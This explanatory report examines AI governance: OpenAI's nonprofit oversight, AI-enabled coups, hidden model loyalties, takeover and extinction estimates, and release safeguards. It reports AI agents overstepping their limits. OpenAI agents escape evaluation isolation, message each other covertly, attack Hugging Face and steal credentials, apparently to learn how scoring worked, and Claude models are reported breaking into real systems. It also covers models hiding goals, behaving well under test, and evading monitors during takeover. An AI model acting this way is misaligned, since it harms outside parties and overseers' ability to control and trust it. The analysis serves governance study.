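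Such a workforce could be openly loyal to one person. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reject these because they would slow the work. The system would then obey a harmful order as long as the order was legal.

A chief executive could also order the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The systems would behave well in tests until armies and governments depended on them. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals. But according to Davidson and colleagues, such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and building it into a major model unnoticed would have been very difficult.

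Even if the models had no special loyalty to them, a few people could gain an advantage by keeping the strongest models to themselves. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, delaying a release by a few months would give insiders far better systems than anyone else's for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

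| Danger | Company decisions behind it | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce loyal to one person | Whose orders the models follow, what they must refuse, and how far they replace staff | Published rules that make models obey the law and refuse to help with coups; outside testing; a continuing role for employees |
| Hidden loyalties | Who can change the training process, how much of it AI runs unwatched, and what auditors may see | Audits with access to training data and code; separate teams for each stage of training; security that also binds top executives |
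| Exclusive access to the strongest systems | Who may use unreleased models, how much computing power they get, and what the company discloses | Logged use; disclosure of internal models' abilities; access for auditors, several public bodies and, where safe, the public |

All this is a forecast about systems well beyond those of April 2025, when the paper came out, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. Coups have been rare in mature democracies. Some evidence also counts against the idea that fewer and fewer companies will lead the field. In a dataset they cite, four groups made the most expensive models up to 2020, and more than twenty have made those since. They expect rising costs and automated research to reverse that trend. Automated research has become more plausible since they wrote, because Anthropic now tells investors that its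 models do a growing part of its research.

### What a nonprofit changes

Unlike many of the other harms, this one easily passes the test of whether a company's decision can cause it. In several of the scenarios, the chief executive causes it.

It is less clear that ordinary shareholders would decide badly. Most would gain nothing from a chief executive's coup, and a new dictator would have little reason to respect their property. The usual argument for a special board, that shareholders profit from a risk while outsiders bear it, is therefore weaker here. Shareholders would want someone to watch the chief executive closely, and a nonprofit removes one group with a reason to do so.

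Davidson and colleagues mention, but do not analyse, a slower way for one group to gain control. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of a country's resources, perhaps without breaking any law. Its shareholders would get richer at every stage, so they would have an incentive to let this continue. A rule against paying out profits helps because the directors would gain nothing personally from the monopoly, although the nonprofit itself could still become enormously rich. In January 2026, OpenAI valued its nonprofit's stake in the commercial company at about $130 billion.

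A nonprofit also has no shares to buy or inherit. A founder with most of a company's votes, such as Musk at SpaceX, can often pass them on to their children, but nobody can bequeath a majority of a nonprofit's board. On this point, the founders' fear supports the nonprofit form.

The nonprofit form does not divide authority, however. A nonprofit's board may consist of a few people who choose their own successors, and the chief executive may be one of them. Altman's first plan would have let five people decide how to use AGI. Musk's proposal for a for-profit called for a board that would eventually have three times as many members. Anyone with the support of three members of a five-person board controls the organization, whether it is a nonprofit or a for-profit.

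A board may also fail to notice the danger. Directors without their own technical staff learn about a model from the managers who built it, and a chief executive who was building hidden loyalties into the company's models would be unlikely to tell the board.

Employees have so far been a stronger check. During the 2017 talks, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on course for AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Musk looked right in November 2023, when employees sided with Altman, the chief executive, against the board and threatened to leave, and OpenAI reinstated him. But Sutskever and Brockman will be proved right if AI takes over employees' work, because the threat to leave will then lose its force.

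### Several overseers instead of one board

Davidson and colleagues propose splitting authority among several parties. They recommend that companies have strong, independent boards and give employees a lasting say, but they do not favour any particular legal form. Companies and governments would sign contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous projects, and regulators could require approval for some of these projects. Armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI would not affect every weapon.

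The overseers must be separate. Suppose an auditor, a regulator and a board each have a 50% chance of discovering a hidden loyalty. If they investigate independently, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three rely on the same report from the chief executive, that chance remains 50%. An overseer's access to information therefore matters as much as its formal powers. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded.

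A nonprofit board could be one of these overseers if it had its own sources of information and did not appoint all the others. Anthropic's arrangement divides power somewhat, since trustees elect most of the directors while the founders hold a narrow majority of votes on most other matters. But the trustees and the founders are both small groups attached to the same company.

Dividing authority gives more people access to models that can design weapons, and any of them might leak or misuse those models. Davidson and colleagues would therefore show military capabilities only to several government bodies, and give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. Government oversight is also risky, because heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislators from all major parties to receive the same information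 as the executive.

They acknowledge that a determined leader might still remove the safeguards one at a time. But they argue that a government acting alone can't change the terms of service for the AI systems it buys, and that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. A nonprofit's directors, by contrast, can often change its rules themselves.

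## Why do extinction and civilisational collapse carry so much weight in the argument?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe may have different outcomes in mind. Extinction means nobody is left. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive but "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Civilisational collapse is a severe and lasting breakdown of the institutions and supply systems that large societies depend on. It might kill billions of people, but the survivors could rebuild.

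The case for a special board relies heavily on the feared harms being irreversible. That is true of extinction and permanent disempowerment, but only partly true of collapse.

### Loss of control

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture from that November in which he explained what he means by an AI takeover. AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, he said, and Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military.

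The most direct route to a takeover starts with a developer that uses AI to improve AI. Its models improve quickly, until humans have little chance of competing with them. Tests may not reveal the models' goals, because models can already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's view that a system trying to escape control could then recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. Christiano adds that if a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the company or the government.

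The developer makes most of the early decisions. It chooses how fast to improve its models, how much research to hand over to them, and how well to test and guard them. Governments choose whether to prepare a way to shut down dangerous systems, and rivals choose whether to slow down too.

According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano thinks developers should now stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, an adversary could steal the methods of a company that had slowed down for safety and race ahead of it.

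In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI can improve itself in this runaway fashion. He accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery, but only towards objectives that people gave them. Biologists have made many of the components of a living cell, yet after seventy years they cannot assemble them into a cell that sustains itself, and Klainerman expects AI to face a similar difficulty. He also asks what optimisation process could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

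This is a good argument against treating an intelligence explosion as certain. It is a weaker reason for calm, because a system might be able to overpower people without a new theory of physics, just by being a much faster engineer and hacker. Klainerman and Christiano also draw opposite conclusions from the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month in autumn 2026. Christiano cites them as a reason for his growing alarm, while Klainerman replies that proving theorems is different from inventing concepts.

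### Pathogens, infrastructure and war

To cause an engineered pandemic, someone would get a model's help to design and make a pathogen, then release it before health agencies could respond. The model's developer decides what the model refuses to explain, who can use the version with fewer restrictions, and whether to publish the model for anyone to copy. Laboratories and their suppliers decide who can get the materials, and governments decide how well to prepare for an outbreak.

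Killing everyone with a pathogen would be very hard. One that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer still considers extinction highly unlikely. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the order of events matters, because an AI system that had already taken control could use one part of the population against another and would have no need to hurry. A pathogen on its own is therefore more likely to cause collapse than extinction, but it could cause extinction if it followed an AI takeover.

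Attacks on infrastructure are a more familiar danger. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

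An event of that size is far short of collapse, which would require the failures to spread and last. A long power cut stops water pumps and payment systems, which disrupts fuel and food deliveries. The attackers would also have to keep undoing the repairs. AI agents might be good at this because they don't need sleep.

Utilities decide whether to keep backups and manual controls, but developers control the agents' access. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that Claude models broke into real systems during tests that Anthropic had mistakenly left connected to the internet. After three such incidents, Anthropic mainly blamed its operations, but after finding a fourth, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Proper isolation, which was Anthropic's responsibility, would have prevented the break-ins in either case.

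In a war, governments make the most important decisions, such as which weapons to deploy and when to fire them. The chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* covers swarms of autonomous weapons and six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. For example, a faulty warning system might report an attack that isn't happening, or a government might launch its missiles early because it fears AI will help an enemy find them. A developer can refuse to supply its models. Nolan reports, for instance, that the government condition Anthropic rejected also covered fully autonomous weapons. But governments may find another supplier.

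### The slow loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that involves no takeover or attack. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending, which depends largely on that pay, makes up about 70%.

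Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so companies have less reason to make what people need. Governments that tax AI profits instead of wages have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, much like states that live on oil revenue. Automated armies and police forces have no officers who might refuse an order. AI also produces more and more of the news, art and companionship that shape what people believe.

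Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but have less and less say over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

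Developers make the technology, but millions of employers, customers, voters and officials decide how far to rely on it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places much of the work of managing this risk outside the developers, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their incomes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, pointing out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far. It is less clear that voters and governments would fail to react during years of visible decline. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the decline might not be visible, because GDP would be growing, and that people would be losing the means to react.

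### Why irreversible harm needs a decision beforehand

Lawsuits, fines and insurance payments come after the harm, so they prevent it only if a company expects to face them. After a collapse, courts might eventually reopen, but the company would probably no longer exist. After a takeover, people might be alive to sue, but no court could enforce its judgment against the AI systems. After extinction, there would be nobody to bring a case. The threat of punishment therefore does almost nothing to deter such harms, so somebody must stop them before they happen.

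Irreversibility also rules out learning from the disaster. Engineers have made aircraft safer by investigating crashes, which works because society survives each crash. Irreversibility makes waiting more valuable too, because a developer can release a withheld model later but may never regain control of a model once it is lost. If a few more weeks of testing could reveal a fatal flaw, the delay may be worthwhile even when releasing the model now looks beneficial on average. But during the delay, users go without the model and a less careful rival may catch up.

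The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, applies similar reasoning in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It calls for a quick response to frequent, fast-spreading harms and steady monitoring of slow ones. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, limits set in advance, and a way to shut the system down.

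None of this requires a nonprofit or a trust, since a regulator could make the decision beforehand just as well, and for every company. The argument for the developer's own board is that it can act earlier. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that regulation applies mainly at release and so largely misses models in internal use. In June 2026 the American government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, but only after Anthropic had released them. That kind of intervention would come too late to stop a model from escaping during testing.

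### What the estimates measure

Amodei estimated a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The figure is often repeated as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but his wording also covers a collapse that people survive. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

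Other estimates also differ in the outcome and the period they cover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several, including estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. The survey figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

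| Who, and when | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Hinton, as Axios reported in September 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | Takeover within a year |
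| Christiano, November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | Takeover within three years if development continues at full speed |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | Median 0.08% by 2030, 2% by 2100 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years |
| The same experts, if progress is rapid | Median 1% by 2030, 10% by 2100 | The same |

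These numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them, and they depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, answering nearly the same question as the surveyed researchers, gave a mean of 50.5%. According to Axios, people inside an AI company may say 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Track records don't settle the matter either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well.

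Breaking the estimates into parts makes them more useful. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. Patel summarised him as thinking that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. If control failed half the time, the risk would be about 17% (⅓ × ½). Christiano did not present this calculation, but it fits his statement that the risk at full speed is significantly more than 10%. Someone who shared Klainerman's doubts might put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 1%, and the same calculation would then give 0.5%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

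The expert panel's estimate for 2030 is also about twelve times higher if progress is rapid. The panel's slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, already looks out of date after the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board, but he sits on that board and its safety committee. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to an acceptable level. Hubinger's warning is less immediate. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the risk from current models low.

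### What a structure is worth at 0.1% and at 10%

Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone, and let *r* be the share of that risk that a governance structure removes. With eight billion people alive, the structure saves an expected *p* × *r* × 8 billion lives. Suppose, using invented figures, that *r* is 1% and that the structure's caution also delays medical advances that would have saved one million people.

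If *p* is 10%, the structure saves an expected eight million lives, far more than the million lost because of it. If *p* is 0.1%, it saves an expected 80,000 and does far more harm than good. The expected lives saved equal the lives lost when *p* is 1.25%. People who disagree about the odds can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same board even when they all take human life seriously.

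The share *r* matters as much as *p*. If the structure removed 10% of the risk instead of 1%, it would break even at a *p* of 0.125%. If it removed none, it would have no value even at a *p* of 50%. Evidence about *r* is easier to find than evidence about *p*, because researchers can't run experiments on extinction but can examine whether a board has ever delayed a model, what information it gets and who can dismiss it.

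The sum counts only people alive now. Anyone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will put the break-even point much lower.

### Objections

That last step again raises the criticism that a large enough loss, multiplied by even a tiny probability, can justify almost any precaution. Most of the estimates in the table are far too high for this criticism to apply, and few passengers would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The criticism does succeed against anyone who relies on the size of the stakes alone, because the same stakes can support opposite policies. OpenAI's founders cited the danger of AGI as a reason to build it before others did, while Christiano cites the danger as a reason to stop improving algorithms. Deciding who is right requires evidence about which policy lowers the risk.

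A second criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. The World Internet Conference says that the most pressing concerns today are crime and other misuse, unreliable information and failures in critical systems, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more achievable first step.

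Christiano also wants better security first, so on this point the two concerns lead to the same work. Public attention doesn't seem to have shifted entirely either. Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before extinction became a mainstream subject. The criticism is stronger when applied to a company, because a board that sees its job as preventing the end of the world may treat everyday harms as someone else's responsibility.

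The slow loss of human influence is a different problem, because there may never be one decision for a board to veto. Each sale of an AI system to an employer could be harmless, and blocking one would send the customer to a competitor. Mehta compares this to banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators checked individual banks but missed risks building up across all of them. He proposes that AI companies send standard reports to a government coordinator, and that safeguards tighten automatically when capabilities grow quickly across the industry. But that system would be set up to detect security failures and loss of control, and would not detect a decline in the influence of wages or votes.

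Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, taxing AI revenue, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence. Nearly all of these measures need governments, and many need several governments to act together. The one relevant decision left to a company's board is whether to lobby against regulation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have a financial incentive to oppose it, but directors who don't share in the profits could tell the company's lobbyists to stop.

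## What can OpenAI's nonprofit stop?

Defenders of OpenAI's nonprofit argue that its directors will halt dangerous work that investors would allow. The directors' duty is to the mission, so they can turn down a profitable release without breaching that duty. To do so, they need legal power over the commercial company, and they need to hear about the danger in time. Officials and critics argued over that legal power for much of 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, which raised doubts about how much the directors hear about such dangers.

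### The 2019 safeguards and the plan to drop them

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in control. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that most directors were independent and that the nonprofit would govern any AGI.

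In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Under the plan in OpenAI (2024), a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI wanted the change so that it could raise more money. It had raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 it thought that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions, and investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI also objected that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission.

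For the plan's critics, that restriction was the point of having a nonprofit. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and several Nobel laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton, used an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, so a competitive advantage could not justify the change by itself. In their view, the public's main reason to want OpenAI ahead of its rivals was its duty to the public, which the plan would remove. They also thought no price could make up for the lost control, and compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

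The signatories also worried about enforcement. The two attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public, whereas only shareholders could sue the directors of an independent PBC.

In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still defended the company's need for capital. OpenAI said that many potential investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, and that others had invested on condition that the structure change soon. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI warned that if it could not keep up, AGI might end up in the hands of a few people and companies with no charitable mission.

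OpenAI was right that a nonprofit has to own a leading model before it can hold one back. But the critics had pointed out that investors' dislike of complicated, capped shares did not explain why the nonprofit should give up control. Later events supported the critics, as OpenAI dropped the cap, issued conventional shares and kept the nonprofit in charge. It has since filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026).

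### The October 2025 settlement

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both agreed not to object to OpenAI's new structure in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists them, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a very similar list a day later.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the commercial company's directors. It can also remove them. As Bracy points out, the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake in the company and still choose the board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote for directors.

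On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC balance several interests. In the hypothetical release decision described earlier, they would have to disregard the $2 billion gain to shareholders and count the expected harm to outsiders in full.

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with authority to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety (OpenAI, 2025). Under the settlement, the committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require extra safeguards, and it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the commercial company but can attend all its board meetings.

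The table extends a comparison in the critics' letter to cover the settlement.

| Safeguard | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | Commercial company's own board | Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Directors' duty | Mission comes first | Balance the mission against other interests | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance on everything else |
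| Duty to the public that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | None for the company's directors | Yes, for the Foundation's directors |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default | No such promise; the Foundation gets access to research and models |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it | Yes | Unknown | Still in the Charter, which the company must publish |

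The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The settlement has some large gaps. Neither agreement defines "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right to approve the company's actions. The Foundation's board may also decide to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to weaken the rights of those shares, but this requirement does not give the attorney general a veto.

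The duty to consider only the mission removes the financial reason to rush a release, but it still lets directors take risks for competitive reasons. OpenAI has argued that its mission will suffer if less public-spirited rivals get ahead. A director who believes this could vote for a dangerous release without considering shareholders at all.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release:

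1. Staff test the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one could create a danger with no precedent.
3. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and recommends release, more testing or better protection.
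4. The chief executive or a designated alternative makes the decision, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.
5. The Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision and can delay or halt the release.

Because the committee comes last, much of its evidence has already passed through people who work for the chief executive. It can ask for more evidence only if it knows what to ask about.

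OpenAI also lets itself relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Because the thresholds for release can change, it is useful that the committee can halt a release even if it meets them.

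People also disagree about what the framework means. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied and that the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026).

When the attorneys general approved the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The best answer so far is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back.

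Kolter's testimony is evidence that the structure changes some decisions, which is the hardest of the five steps to establish. It doesn't show how large those changes are. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A company may never resist its overseers because it respects them, or because they have never asked it to give up much.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

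Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not. Under the memorandum, OpenAI had a year to add a second such director, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers better protection than earlier proposals. But she doubts that directors with seats on both boards can ignore the money, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on their separate duties, which the commercial company's compliance chief helps to provide.

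The overlap matters most if the committee makes an expensive demand. Nine directors can outvote two, and the Foundation's board can change the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general. But directors who sit on both boards know the business well, and a completely separate board might have more trouble finding out what the company is doing.

A year after the settlement, critics wrote in the *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control but not their intent. They suspected that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. They also listed directors' financial interests in OpenAI's business partners, including shares that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. They complained that OpenAI had removed the mention of safety from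 its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams in about two years.

Christiano has publicly warned of an AI takeover since his appointment, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that he was appointed for public relations. The more serious problem is that he has only one of 11 votes.

OpenAI rejects part of the complaint about its safety teams. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI described its restructuring as maintaining the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". That may be true of its legal structure, since no other leading developer has a nonprofit committee with a written power to halt releases, but most of the critics' complaints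 are about how OpenAI uses that structure.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The structure faced its most serious test when nobody had asked to release anything. Not For Private Gain (2026), by the coalition behind the open letter, reconstructs what happened from OpenAI's technical report, outside investigations and news reports.

In May 2026, models that OpenAI was training got out of their closed environment and onto the internet. Agents meant to work in isolation also began exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation of the models' hacking skills but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and restarted the evaluations three days later.

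The agents then got back onto the internet and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. An August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

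OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the evaluations before the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, but the investigation began after the harm.

The memorandum may help explain how the committee could miss such warnings. It entitles Kolter to the information that the commercial company's directors regularly receive, along with anything else they receive about safety. If managers don't think a problem is worth reporting to those directors, this provision doesn't require them to report it to Kolter.

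It is also doubtful that investors wanted to take a risk here that a nonprofit would have refused. The attack exposed OpenAI's own systems and left it facing a lawsuit, so shareholders had good reason to want it stopped. Much of the failure seems to have come from inattention, which changing the directors' motives does not fix.

Money may still have played a part. OpenAI admitted that the software it uses to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on the evaluations involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, and that it carries a computing overhead of about 20%. An overhead of that size gives any commercial laboratory a reason to monitor less, though nobody has shown that OpenAI left the monitors off to save money. A board that ignores profit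 might insist on the monitoring despite the expense.

### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's response

On 16 November 2026, California attorney general Rob Bonta, who had agreed to the restructuring, sued OpenAI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

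A state could also make these accusations against a company with ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's special structure gave Bonta regular meetings with its managers and a formal agreement to cite, but it did not prevent the events that led to the suit.

OpenAI had responded to the break-in well before the state sued, calling the incident a potential "warning shot" for loss of control. It promised more secure research environments and wider monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, and it took steps to slow its training. It also wrote to California's governor in favour of stronger safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. In asking for outside audits, OpenAI conceded, at least in part, that its internal checks are not enough.

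The short slowdown ended on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its largest training run. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. As the coalition Not For Private Gain complained that month, OpenAI had listed protective measures for Astra but had not yet written the standard into the framework. The coalition did credit OpenAI with pausing some of the work on Astra earlier.

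### What a veto over release leaves uncovered

A model can do harm at every stage before release. Thieves can steal it during training, and agents can attack outsiders during testing, as they did in July. Misaligned models in internal use and insiders seeking power also pose dangers before release. A committee that acts only when the company proposes a release would be too late for all of these.

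OpenAI warned in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that a model able to get around OpenAI's isolated environments and monitors could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The framework called for safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber abilities. But outsiders have little power to enforce these rules. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for violating a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, but Not For Private Gain interprets that document as applying largely to models that the company releases. OpenAI (2026) answers that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, but those are the practices it could most easily drop.

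The committee may be able to stop more than releases. Under the memorandum, it oversees safety in both the development and deployment of models, and it has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Read broadly, these powers would let it stop a training run or a risky evaluation. But the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases, and the unpublished contract may be narrower.

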